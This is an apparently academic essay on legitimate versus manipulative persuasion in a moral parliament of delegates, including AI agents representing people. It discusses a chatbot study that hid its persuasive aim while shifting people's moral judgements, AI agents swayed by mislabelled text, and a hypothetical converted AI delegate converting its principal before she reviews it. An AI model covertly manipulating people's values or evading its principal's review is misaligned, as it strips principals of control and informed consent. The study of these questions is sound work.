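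Many philosophers disagree, since a cruel person seems to have a reason to stop being cruel whatever he wants. A moral parliament doesn't have to settle this disagreement. Even if everyone has a reason to keep graves dry, a welfare delegate's job is to act on the reasons its principals recognise.

Hafer and Landa (2007), in *Deliberation as Self-Discovery and Institutions for Political Speech*, give a formal model in which listeners accept a message because their existing beliefs entail it, not because they trust the speaker. Listeners can still learn from the message, because nobody works out everything that follows from their beliefs. Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, compares working out these implications to solving a puzzle with too many possible solutions to try. The listener has all the clues and recognises the solution when somebody shows it to her. But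 people have different puzzles, so an argument that "resonates" with one listener may not persuade another.

Speakers don't always want to offer such arguments. In *Rules of Debate*, Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008) model listeners who each have one of two underlying reasons, 0 or 1, but don't know which. An argument for 1, no matter who makes it, convinces exactly those listeners whose reason is 1. Each listener then takes a position equal to the probability she gives to her reason being 1, and a speaker's payoff falls by the square of the distance between that position and his own.

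Suppose a single speaker at 1 faces a listener who starts at 0.5. If he stays silent, he loses 0.25. If he speaks, he has a 50% chance of convincing her and losing nothing. If he fails, there is a probability q that she works out what the failure means and moves to 0, which costs him 1. Otherwise she stays at 0.5, assuming she thinks speakers are equally likely to hold either view. His expected loss from speaking is

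½ × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.25] = 0.125 + 0.375q

This is less than 0.25 only if q is below one third. A delegate facing perceptive colleagues may therefore withhold an argument that would have helped some of them. People seem to differ in this kind of perceptiveness. In a deliberation experiment reported in *Cognition and Strategy*, Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2007) found that participants varied in how well they understood what different kinds of information implied.

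Landa concludes that less sophisticated listeners may hear more arguments, because speakers risk less by trying arguments on them. But these listeners also have a greater need to hear both sides. Someone who leans towards a policy and hears only arguments for it may keep supporting it even though none of those arguments resonated and an argument against it would have.

The model assumes that an argument which convinces a listener has revealed a reason she really had. With real listeners, being convinced is a less reliable sign of such a reason. The AI agents that Batra and colleagues tested gave extra weight to a peer's text when a label falsely described it as their own earlier opinion. A parliament therefore needs to do more than ask whether a delegate was convinced to check what follows from the delegate's values.

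### Arguments, attacks and audiences

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* offers a way to argue from the listener's own values. It starts from a model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which contains only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A defensible position is a group of arguments that don't attack each other and that, between them, attack every argument that attacks the group.

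Bench-Capon adds the value that each argument promotes, such as life or property, and audiences that each have their own ranking of those values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, even if both arguments promote the same value or the audience hasn't ranked the two values.

His main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from Carla's house while she is out.

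| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | – |
| B. It is wrong to infringe property rights | Property | A |
| C. If Hal compensates Carla, he hasn't infringed her rights | Property | B |
| D. Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so he needn't pay | Life | C |

People who put life first accept A because B's attack on it fails. People who put property first also accept A, because C survives D's attack and defeats B. They disagree only about whether Hal must pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience should accept it, however it ranks the values, and "subjectively acceptable" if only some should. An objectively acceptable argument can still be unsound.

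### The graves and the water

In the reservoir parliament, the argument "Water for 200,000" promotes welfare and the argument "Do not disturb the graves" promotes ancestral duty. The two arguments attack each other. The welfare delegate and the ancestor delegate each keep the argument that promotes the value they represent, and neither has made a mistake.

Now somebody produces a record showing that villagers moved the graves out of the valley decades ago. Bench-Capon ranks facts above every value for every audience, because preferring a value to a fact would be wishful thinking. The record therefore defeats the argument about graves under both rankings, and nothing is left to attack the argument about water.

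| | Audience that puts welfare first | Audience that puts ancestral duty first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts before the record appears | Water for 200,000 | Do not disturb the graves |
| Accepts afterwards | The record; water for 200,000 | The record; water for 200,000 |

The ancestor delegate now votes for the reservoir, but its ranking hasn't changed. If the next proposal would flood a valley that still has graves in it, the delegate will resist as firmly as before.

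If an opponent calls the record a forgery, two factual claims attack each other and both attacks succeed. Bench-Capon lets listeners believe whichever claim suits them, so a persuader has to settle the facts first. This protects a delegate from doubtful evidence, although a good enough forgery would still be persuasive.

A more serious weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a fact. If a welfare delegate could label "The dead cannot be harmed" a fact, that claim would defeat many arguments from ancestral duty for every audience. The ancestor delegate's ranking would no longer protect most of what it was meant to protect, even though the ranking itself hadn't changed. Only claims that delegates can check without first agreeing about values should get the top rank.

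### Gaps in the ranking

The consent delegates also argue, "Nobody should have to move without consent". This argument and "Water for 200,000" attack each other. Once the record has removed the graves from the debate, the ancestor delegate has to choose between water and consent. Its principals put ancestral duty above both but may never have compared the two. Without a ranking, both attacks succeed and the delegate can defend either position.

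Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, consider this normal. They agree with the philosopher John Searle that people's rankings are usually a product of reasoning about what to do, not something they bring to it. Their version of the framework allows partial rankings, which a debate can then complete. Two complete rankings fit what the ancestor delegate's principals have said:

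- ancestral duty, welfare, consent
- ancestral duty, consent, welfare

The delegate's values don't imply either ranking. An argument for either one therefore adds something new to those values, though it doesn't contradict them. The delegate may vote for whichever ranking it hears argued first. Until somebody can ask the principals, the 35 ancestor delegates might do better to divide their votes between the two positions.

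### Arguments about the ranking itself

Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in *Value-based Argumentation* that the listener's ranking of values determines which arguments work, so persuaders often can't use the arguments that they themselves found convincing. If no argument works under the listener's ranking, the persuader must first get the listener to accept a different ranking.

A strict reading of the proposal would forbid this, but many respectable moral arguments work this way. Suppose someone asks the ancestor delegate whether it would let a child in the city die of cholera to keep one grave dry. The delegate has always put ancestral duty above welfare, but it can't bring itself to say yes. People often revise their moral views after questions like this, and many are glad they did.

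The proposal rules out very little if whatever a delegate feels after a vivid story counts as a value it already had, because the graveyard speech would then pass too. This is a problem for a defender who says that the delegate must have cared about the child all along and that the question only revealed it. Williams would have some sympathy with that defence, since he thought deliberation included imagination and could give a person new motivations, but he also accepted that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion.

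The delegate can find a better reply in the framework itself. It ranks kinds of value and ignores amounts, so a child's life and a slightly lower water bill both count as welfare. No sensible person would weigh them equally. The cholera question may therefore show only that "duty before welfare" was a poor summary of what the principals believe. The delegate can check this by finding out, for example, whether families who honour their ancestors have ever moved a grave to make room for a hospital.

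The whole test should concern the principals, as that evidence does. A human delegate might have a niece in the city who gets sick from the water. An argument about the niece would start from something the delegate cares about, but her principals didn't send her to represent her niece.

### Agreement without conversion

Delegates can often agree on what to do while keeping their own rankings of values. Black and Atkinson, in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, describe a system in which two software agents exchange arguments for and against possible actions. Each agent estimates which value is most likely to persuade the other, and lowers its estimate for a value when an argument based on it fails.

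In one example, two agents are planning a Saturday together. The first cares most about company and the second about saving money. The first proposes a restaurant because it would offer company, but the second thinks it is too far away. The first then recommends a picnic because the spot is nearby, but the second would rather do something new. They agree on the picnic when the first points out that it is cheap. The second agent still cares most about money, and the first has done nothing dishonest if it believes the picnic is cheap.

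Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, used 1.8 million simulated runs to test a closely related system that did not estimate the listener's values. Each run gave two agents random rankings of two to ten values and divided a random set of arguments equally between them. The researchers compared the dialogues with a procedure that skipped discussion and looked for an action both agents already found acceptable.

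That procedure failed more than half the time. By comparison, up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement, depending on the numbers of values, actions and arguments. The dialogue also succeeded whenever the agents had an acceptable action in common at the start.

Black and Bentley also scored the results, giving an action 3 points if both agents would have accepted it after hearing every argument, 2 if only one would have, and 1 if neither would have. Failure to agree got 0. The procedure without discussion scored higher than dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. With only two actions to choose from, the two methods tied more often than dialogue won.

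The scoring somewhat favours dialogue. If the agents started with several acceptable actions in common, Black and Bentley counted only the worst one. They also treated any agreement as better than none, whereas a principal may prefer no deal to a terrible one. This second choice matters most when there are many arguments. If the agents between them hold every possible argument, each agent's most important value provides an objection to every action, so both would reject any agreement they reach if they heard all the arguments. Black and Bentley found that agreements were likely to have this flaw once the agents held more than about 80% of the possible arguments between them.

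The simulations show that exchanging arguments can help agents with fixed rankings find agreements, at least in randomly generated disputes. None of the simulated agents tried to mislead the others, so the results don't measure how well such agents resist an opponent who does.

### One acceptable step at a time

Even without an opponent like that, delegates can reason from their own values to a result that their principals would hate. Black and Atkinson give an example in abstract symbols, which would fit a choice between a canal and a pipeline:

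| Delegate | Ranking | Knows in favour | Knows against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | Graves, jobs, savings, wildlife | The pipeline saves money | The canal would drain a marsh |
| Wildlife | Wildlife, jobs, savings, graves | The canal creates jobs | The canal would cut through a burial mound |

The wildlife delegate recommends the canal because it would create jobs. The ancestor delegate ranks jobs above savings and agrees. Each knows the one fact that would have made the other refuse, but under the system's rules an agent objects only to actions it finds unacceptable itself. If they had shared everything, both would have rejected the canal and accepted the pipeline.

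A skilled opponent can do something similar on purpose by exploiting gaps in a ranking. Suppose the ancestor delegate's principals have said only that duty to the dead comes before welfare. An opponent who wants to evict a family from a house built over old graves might proceed like this:

1. The opponent reminds the delegate that duty comes before welfare, which is what its principals said.
2. It argues that a city's need for water matters more than a few households' refusal to move. The delegate has no instructions about this and agrees that welfare comes before consent.
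3. It points out that duty must therefore come before consent, so the parish may evict the family.

The delegate has never contradicted its principals, yet they might be appalled, especially if some of them live in houses like that one. The delegate made its mistake in the second step, when it turned a judgement about a whole city's water into a general ranking of values. Bench-Capon and colleagues hold that nobody can rank values outside a particular context, so the delegate should have refused to apply its conclusion about the reservoir to the house.

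A longer chain of smaller steps would be harder to catch. Systematic moral theories lend themselves to arguments from consistency, which often take this form. Small doubts also add up. If a delegate is 95% confident in each of 14 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so it can reasonably accept every step and still reject the conclusion.

A delegate that finds a conclusion abhorrent can also reason backwards and decide that one of the steps must be wrong, even if it can't say which. Bench-Capon and colleagues allow for something similar in their example of a politician who can't risk proposing higher taxes, and so excludes every argument that ends in a tax rise before deciding which values to put first.

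Principals could give their delegates a similar list of forbidden conclusions, such as evicting anyone from a family home. This would stop the opponent at the third step, however persuasive the first two were. But the list would also block good arguments. Principals who had forbidden moving any grave would never find out that their own tradition allows it with the proper rites.

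## The principal's endorsement as a test

Principals who learned about the rites could lift their own ban on moving graves. This suggests a simpler way to judge a change in a delegate's values, which is to ask the delegate's principal. In the simplest version of this test, the change is legitimate if the principal endorses it and illegitimate otherwise.

The test suits a parliament whose delegates cannot agree on whether the dead can be wronged. They don't have to decide whether flooding a grave wrongs anyone, because the test depends on whether the principals whose representation is at stake endorse the persuasion. If those principals are content, it is hard to see who could complain on their behalf.

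But "endorses" can mean several things. The parliament might ask before or after the delegate's values shift. It might ask the actual principal, or try to work out what she would say if she knew more and thought more clearly. It also has to decide whether to ask about the delegate's new values or the process that produced them.

### Four routes to one value

Suppose an ancestor delegate answers to a single person, Ines, who tends her family's graves and believes that the dead have claims of their own. The delegate comes to believe instead that graves matter only so far as living people mourn at them. It could have got there in any of these ways:

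- It reads in the parish accounts that a stonemason invented the custom of tending graves to sell headstones, and the custom loses its hold on the delegate.
- A colleague points out that it has voted nine times to build over unmarked paupers' graves that nobody visits. It can find no good reason for treating those graves differently.
- For three weeks, a welfare delegate describes children dying of thirst, although the city has plenty of water and the reservoir would only make it cheaper. The ancestor delegate becomes too frightened to care about the dead.
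- The delegate is an AI agent, and a technician retrains it overnight.

The table shows how each version of the test would probably judge these shifts.

| Who answers, and about what | New fact | Consistency argument | Fear appeals | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines beforehand, about the new value | No | No | No | No |
| Ines beforehand, about the process | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ines afterwards, if her values haven't changed, about the new value | No | No | No | No |
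| Ines afterwards, if she now agrees with the delegate, about the new value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ines afterwards, if she now agrees with the delegate, about the process | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |
| An idealised Ines, about the new value | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| An idealised Ines, about the process | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four answers in each row about the new value are the same because all four routes lead to that value. A parliament that asks only whether Ines likes her delegate's new outlook therefore cannot find out whether somebody manipulated the delegate. It can tell a sound argument from a night of retraining only by asking how the delegate's outlook changed.

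### Asking beforehand

The strictest version requires Ines to have approved the new value before her delegate adopted it. The argument for this is that she gave the delegate its seat to serve the values she held at the time. It protects her from the fear appeals and the technician, but it also rules out the argument about the paupers' graves, which she might have found convincing. People seldom approve in advance of a value they have yet to learn. (Agnes Callard describes an exception in *Aspiration* (2018), where someone takes a music class because she hopes to come to love music that still bores her.)

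L. A. Paul gives a further reason to distrust advance refusals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has done it is delighted, but no human can know what it is like, so your present preferences are a poor guide. Most arguments in a parliament don't have this problem. Ines can read and understand the case about the paupers' graves before she decides whether her delegate may act on it.

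Nora Ammann raises a related objection in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which treats human values as malleable. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change, and a veto on every new value would rule out both. The objection is weaker for delegates than for people, because a veto on the delegate's values leaves Ines free to change her own and send new instructions. The main drawback for Ines is that she may never hear about an argument that would have changed her mind.

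Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how far the person directs it and can stop or redirect it along the way. The retraining clearly fails this test because the delegate could do nothing about it. But the criterion was made for people changing their own values, and a delegate can direct its own change and still let its principal down. For example, an ancestor delegate might reason freely and carefully for a month and come to reject everything Ines believes.

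Ines could instead approve certain processes in advance. She might tell her delegate to listen to evidence and arguments about consistency, to ignore anyone who tries to frighten it, and to not let anyone retrain it. This version of the test sorts the four shifts as most people would, and it lets the delegate learn things Ines didn't foresee.

The test has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide which kind of influence each speech is, which brings back the disputes about defining manipulation. Fear would be reasonable if the city really were running dry, so Ines's instruction to ignore frightening speeches might make her delegate ignore a real emergency. Second, she has approved consistency arguments without knowing where they lead, and a chain of plausible steps can end with the parish evicting a family.

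A persuader might also have manipulated Ines before she gave her instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly think that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, and medical ethicists often require that a patient's consent to treatment be free of it. If endorsement is a kind of consent, it counts only when nobody has manipulated the endorser. The test is therefore circular as a definition of manipulation, though it might still help detect it.

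### Asking afterwards

If the parliament waits until after the shift, Ines can learn from the debate too. The idea that later approval makes a value one's own has a respectable history. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about which desires to act on. One addict may hate his craving, while another is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict's desire was his own in a way the unwilling addict's was not. He later added that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire.

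That last claim is a problem for the endorsement test. Someone who can change what Ines values can usually change what she approves of as well. Suppose the welfare delegate tells Ines its stories of thirst, and she too stops believing in duties to the dead. When the parliament asks whether her delegate's shift was legitimate, she judges it by her new values and says yes. The test therefore misses manipulation that changes the principal's own values, and catches only attempts that failed or wore off.

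It helps a little to ask Ines whether she approves of how her view changed, as well as of the view itself. She might keep her new view of graves and still be furious to learn that the city was never short of water. Her anger would be good evidence that something went wrong, because she would be objecting to how she was persuaded even though she likes the result. But a thorough persuader can change her opinion of the process too. She may say that the stories exaggerated but opened her eyes, which is much like what people say after a sincere change of heart.

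Gerald Dworkin tried to exclude such cases by requiring what he called procedural independence. On his account, a person's approval of her desires shows autonomy only if other people haven't interfered with her ability to reflect on them. He saw that this requires distinguishing influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them. But the endorsement test was supposed to provide this distinction, so it can't depend on our already having one.

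In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by how it developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Ines would presumably have objected in the first week if she had watched somebody frighten her delegate with an invented drought. Christman's test therefore catches some manipulation that a test of her present approval would miss.

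Christman also had to require that nothing inhibit the person's ability to reflect, which looks like Dworkin's problem again. This version may be easier to handle, because we can test someone's ability to reflect on subjects the persuader never mentioned. If Ines can no longer state the case for her old view, or gets upset when anyone asks about it, we have reason to doubt her approval, whatever the truth about the dead. A clever manipulator could leave these abilities intact, so passing such a test would be much weaker evidence than failing it.

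### Giving the earlier self a say

The parliament could refuse to treat Ines's latest opinion as final. The blog post *Choosing for changing selves I* asks which values should decide a choice that may change them. Someone who thinks parenthood would change her priorities could decide using her present priorities or the ones she expects to have. In his 2019 book of the same title, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value.

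Averaging would give Ines some protection, because if her earlier and later values counted equally, a complete conversion would shift only half of her say. But the welfare delegate would gain that half whether it had used a good argument or three weeks of scare stories. Pettigrew proposed averaging as a way to choose when one's values change, and he didn't mean it as a test of what changed them.

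Politicians face a version of this problem at every election. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, describes "anticipatory" representation, in which legislators try to please the voters they will face at the next election, not just keep the promises they made at the last one. This gives them a reason to change voters' minds before then. Mansbridge distinguishes educating voters, which works through arguments on the merits and serves their interests, from manipulating them. Re-election doesn't show which of these a legislator has done, so Mansbridge judges anticipatory representation partly by the quality of the exchange between legislators and voters.

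Ines's delegate has the same incentive. If her later approval makes its shift legitimate, a converted delegate can protect itself by converting her before she reviews its work.

Perhaps there was never a time before anyone tried to influence Ines, in which case we can't avoid these problems by going back to what she thought then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a "constructivist" tradition, according to which representatives help create the interests and preferences they claim to speak for. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, starts from evidence that people's preferences depend on their context. She proposes judging representation by its "reflexivity", roughly, whether people can notice and contest how representatives shape what they want.

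Even if Ines had no opinion about reservoirs until an ancestor delegate asked for her support, her earlier values can still serve as a baseline. The delegate has its seat because of those values, and the welfare delegate didn't influence them.

### A judge who missed the debate

A person whose own values have changed no longer holds the old ones, and so can't judge the change by them. A delegate's principal may still be able to. Ines was at home while the welfare delegate told its stories, so she can judge her delegate's new values by her own, which haven't changed. As long as the persuasion has reached only the delegate, her approval doesn't come from the same values she is judging.

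The principal can't properly judge an argument without hearing it. If she hears nothing, she will reject the new value because it isn't hers, and the test will prevent learning. If she hears everything her delegate heard, she may fall for whatever it fell for. The arguments that reach her have also been selected for persuasiveness, because each has already convinced a delegate whose job was to resist it.

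How much Ines's review adds depends on whether she and her delegate make the same mistakes. Suppose half the arguments in the debate are sound and half are tricks. The delegate accepts 60% of the sound ones and 30% of the tricks, so a third of the arguments that convince it are tricks. Ines then hears the arguments that convinced it.

| How Ines responds | Tricks among the arguments that convince both |
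|---|---|
| At the same rates, but independently of the delegate | 20% |
| Exactly as the delegate did | 33% |

In the first case, the principal's endorsement filters out many tricks, but she also rejects 40% of the sound arguments that her delegate accepted. In the second, her endorsement adds nothing. Under these assumptions, a principal gains most from reviewing a delegate whose weaknesses differ from hers. A person may therefore be a better check on an AI delegate than a copy of the same model, although the person and the delegate could still share a weakness for a confident tone or a moving story.

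It also matters who explains the change to Ines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge distinguishes choosing a representative who already wants what you want from monitoring and punishing one who doesn't. A like-minded representative only needs to explain herself, ideally in a conversation where both sides ask questions and check whether they still agree. This works well for ordinary decisions. But Ines trusted her representative's explanations because the two of them wanted the same things, and after a value shift they no longer do. One of the ancestor delegates who wasn't convinced should therefore be present for the explanation too.

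*Political Representation* (2006), a blog post about Mansbridge's view, considers New Zealand's trade talks with China, which a Green Party leader had criticised for their secrecy. It suggests that the government could legitimately negotiate in private if it published the results and justified them to voters, who could judge the justification at the next election. The same approach would suit most bargains in a moral parliament. Ines can look at a protected burial ground and decide whether it was worth a vote, but she has no such independent check on a value shift, because the justification she must judge is the argument that changed her delegate's mind.

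### Five minutes with a chatbot

How easily could someone change the values of a principal like Ines? Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this on 53 young adults in Hong Kong (average age 23). In each of eight rounds, participants read about an act such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again. In half the rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and in the other half it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

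The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for a stricter judgement if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. It was instructed to raise considerations such as foreseeable harm or pressure on the wrongdoer, mostly through questions, and never to reveal which way it was pushing. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated the events again.

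| What the chatbot did | First rating | After five minutes | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report the changes as Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations. A d of 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. For stricter judgements, d was 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, though the paper's abstract gives the later figure as 2.07. For more lenient ones, it was 0.83 and then 1.05. The effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved was much less consistent.

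The immediate shift is better established than the lasting one. High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing ratings that started on the same side of the scale. Over the five minutes, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about changed. But over the next two weeks, high ratings from the neutral rounds fell without any persuasion, and the comparison for low ratings was inconclusive. They also describe the effects as strengthening, but the further change after the first day was not statistically significant.

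A more basic problem is that nobody in the neutral rounds spent five minutes thinking about the event. Some people might have moderated their ratings after an even-handed discussion, or after thinking alone. Without a round of that kind, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's pushing from the effect of reflection.

Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it as much as one that talks about cats.

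It isn't clear that the chatbot manipulated anyone. It was instructed to make people's judgements "more justified and more reflective", and the considerations it raised were often relevant. But it hid its aim, and it would have argued the other way if the participant's first rating had been on the other side of 5. A participant who now approves of her new rating may be approving of better reasoning or of wherever the chatbot happened to push her, and we can't tell which from her approval alone.

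The participants also judged cases that the researchers had picked because opinions about them were moderate. Ines has tended graves all her life, so five minutes might not change her mind. Even so, the results are a reason to be careful about how a principal hears her delegate's case, especially if the delegate is an AI agent that has already changed sides.

### Which idealised principal?

If the actual Ines is too easy to influence, the parliament could ask what she would endorse if she had all the relevant facts and plenty of time to think. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more relies on a similar idea. This test is attractive because an idealised Ines could learn from good arguments and see through the invented drought.

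Correcting Ines's factual mistakes is the easy part of idealising her. If she knew how much water the city had, she would not approve of what the scare stories did to her delegate. But knowing every fact about the valley doesn't determine whether she should still believe in duties to the dead, and people who design an idealised Ines have to decide what else to expose her to. They have to decide whether she should hear the hour-long speech about the flooded graveyard, which might help her grasp what flooding means or might overwhelm her. They also have to decide whether she should read the philosophers who deny that the dead have claims before or after she spends a year tending graves.

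The obvious answer is to include influences that improve her judgement and leave out those that distort it. That leads to a regress:

1. To find out whether an influence on the delegate was legitimate, the parliament asks an idealised Ines.
2. To construct her, it has to know which influences on Ines are legitimate.
3. To find that out, it can only ask another idealised Ines, and it has to construct her as well.

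The parliament also can't rely on the first idealised Ines who approves of how she was formed. One who heard the graveyard speech may be grateful for it, one who never heard it may be relieved, and each would recommend the process that produced her.

Philosophers who define a person's good by what she would want with full information face related problems. David Sobel (1994) doubted that anyone could take in all the lives open to her from a single point of view, since living one life changes how the next one seems. Connie Rosati (1995) objected that a person with that much information might be too different from the original person to speak for her. On that view, Ines could reasonably ask why a fully informed version of herself should get to give away her seat.

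One way to stop the regress is to let the actual Ines choose the procedure, for instance by saying that she trusts whatever she would think after a month considering both sides' best arguments. This is workable, but it makes the test a version of approving a process in advance, with the same weaknesses.

Alternatively, the parliament could consider every reasonable way of idealising Ines and act only where they all agree. Any sensible idealisation would reject secret retraining, and most would let her delegate read the parish accounts. They would probably disagree about a vivid speech or a difficult moral argument. Idealised endorsement can therefore confirm the easy cases, but it gives little help with the hard ones, which are the reason a test is needed.

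### Telling the principal everything

A more practical fix is to count Ines's endorsement only if she knows how the shift happened. This works well against influence that depends on secrecy. She is unlikely to approve once she learns that a technician retrained her delegate, or that the city had plenty of water all along. It also covers a speaker who studied her delegate's weaknesses, since she can find out why the speaker told the story about the grandmother.

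Disclosure also eases the problem of exposure, because one can describe a trick without performing it. Ines can read that a delegate spent three weeks on invented tales of thirst without sitting through any of them. She can't read the full argument about the paupers' graves without being exposed to it, but argument is the sort of influence she has least reason to avoid. The main exception is a bad argument that looks good, which can mislead her as easily as it misled her delegate, so she needs someone to argue against it as well as someone to disclose it.

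Ines would do best to hear about the process first, before the persuaders reach her, and only then hear the arguments at length. Someone who reviews her AI agent's decisions every evening could follow the same order.

Knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it from working. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers warned them about the bias. If Ines hears the scare stories as well as the warning, she may still come away frightened. Teng and colleagues don't report whether participants in the chatbot study approved of their new ratings after learning about the chatbot's instructions, which would be useful to know.

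An AI delegate may also have no accurate account to disclose, because the models that Batra and colleagues tested had often settled on a new answer before writing any reasoning.

Even with perfect disclosure, a principal can reject a change that came from fair persuasion or endorse one that came from manipulation. Ines might read the whole record, agree that nobody tricked or pressured her delegate, and still want her seat back because she believes in duties to the dead. The argument about the paupers' graves would not become manipulation because she refused to endorse its result. Or she might have given up her belief in those duties last winter and be pleased to find that a technician has changed her delegate to match. That wouldn't excuse the technician, who had no idea what she thought.

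Her answer does settle whether the delegate may use her seat to pursue its new values. The seat exists to give her values their share of influence, so her informed refusal should be enough to take it back, even if the delegate changed its mind for excellent reasons. Endorsement is therefore a much better test of a delegate's authority than of how others persuaded it.

### Groups and theories

Most delegates answer to more than one person. Suppose the 35 ancestor seats represent 3,500 people. After full disclosure, 2,100 of them endorse the delegates' new view of graves and 1,400 reject it. If a majority can endorse on behalf of everyone, all 35 seats now serve the welfare side, and the 1,400 lose the 14 seats their numbers justify. If endorsement has to be unanimous, the delegates must defend a belief that 2,100 of the people they represent no longer hold.

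Dividing the seats avoids both results. Twenty-one delegates would keep their new values and 14 would return to the old ones. But if members endorse the new view because they now share it, the parliament could have reached the same allocation by counting opinions again. A group's endorsement adds something only when members approve of a view they don't hold, perhaps because they trust their delegates' judgement more than their own.

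The result also depends on how one defines the group. If its members are the people who believe in duties to the dead, anyone who gives up that belief leaves the group, and those who remain will always reject the shift. If its members are the people on a fixed list, the group can endorse giving up the belief that brought it together. A parliament has to choose between these definitions before it asks anyone, or each side will choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

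An audience may treat someone as speaking for a group even though nobody elected or appointed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Wendy Salkin's work on these informal representatives, who may not even know they have the role. If the parliament needed somebody to endorse a shift on behalf of the ancestors' descendants, the welfare delegates could start treating a friendly descendant as the group's spokesman, but his approval would be very weak evidence that the others endorsed the shift.

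A moral theory can't approve of anything the way Ines can. The natural person to ask is the one who assigned the seats, but she doesn't represent the theories equally. In Bostrom's example, she favours egoism by a wide margin, and the seats were supposed to protect utilitarianism from that imbalance. If the utilitarian delegates became egoists and the parliament asked whether she minded, her answer would mostly reflect the egoism that had just gained their votes.

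One could ask instead what the theory implies about the shift. This works if the theory implies that its followers must not abandon it, but not all theories do. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory may imply that people should stop believing in it if this would best achieve its aims. Under utilitarianism, whether it is right to retrain the theory's own delegates depends only on the effect on total happiness. If the technician's work ended a deadlock that was making everyone miserable, it would be right according to the theory, although no utilitarian would be left in the parliament.

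## Loyalty in AI agents that represent people

Ines can take back her seat once she learns that her delegate's values have changed. Until then she relies on its loyalty, meaning its faithfulness to her values and interests when others try to influence it. She relies on that loyalty most if the delegate is an AI agent, because it may take part in hundreds of debates she never hears about.

Loyalty is easy to confuse with stubbornness. Suppose a colleague shows Ines's delegate genuine records proving that villagers moved the graves long ago. A stubborn delegate keeps defending the valley, while a loyal one checks the records and changes its vote, because Ines wants to protect the valley only for its graves. If a welfare delegate then spends three weeks describing an invented drought, neither changes its vote. Someone who saw only the second debate couldn't tell which delegate was loyal, so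 a test of loyalty has to include cases where the delegate should change its vote.

### The outcome she would have reached herself

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) call an agent a good representative if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person there, or one worth the same on average. They considered requiring the agent to say exactly what the person would have said, but found this both too strong and too weak. Much of what people say has no effect on the outcome, so a delegate needn't copy the person's turns of phrase, but the requirement is also too weak because small differences can grow as other participants respond to them.

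Their measure is the largest gap, across a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, between

E[value of the outcome with Ines] and E[value of the outcome with her agent]

where E is the average over chance. The range of procedures matters. Under majority rule, a delegate on the losing side of a 90–10 vote could say anything without changing the result, so it would pass. Under a lottery, the same delegate's vote would count, and a bad one would show.

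Jarrett and colleagues tested language models as stand-ins for people, using data from 2,290 people in the UK. In groups of three to five, people wrote opinions on political questions, then each criticised a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator, which revised it in response. The researchers then replaced people's criticisms with ones written by language models, and used another model to estimate how much those people would agree with the final statements. Models without special training significantly reduced estimated agreement among the people they stood in for. Models trained on other participants' criticisms caused little or no reduction.

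The participants never saw each other's messages, so nobody could try to persuade the representatives. When persuasion is possible, Jarrett and colleagues' criterion becomes awkward. If Ines would have fallen for the invented drought, her delegate must also fall for it to reach the same outcome, and a delegate that reasons better than she does fails the criterion too. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), agents standing in for real groups agreed more than the people had and tended to move towards the correct answer, so by this criterion they were poor representatives even when they were right.

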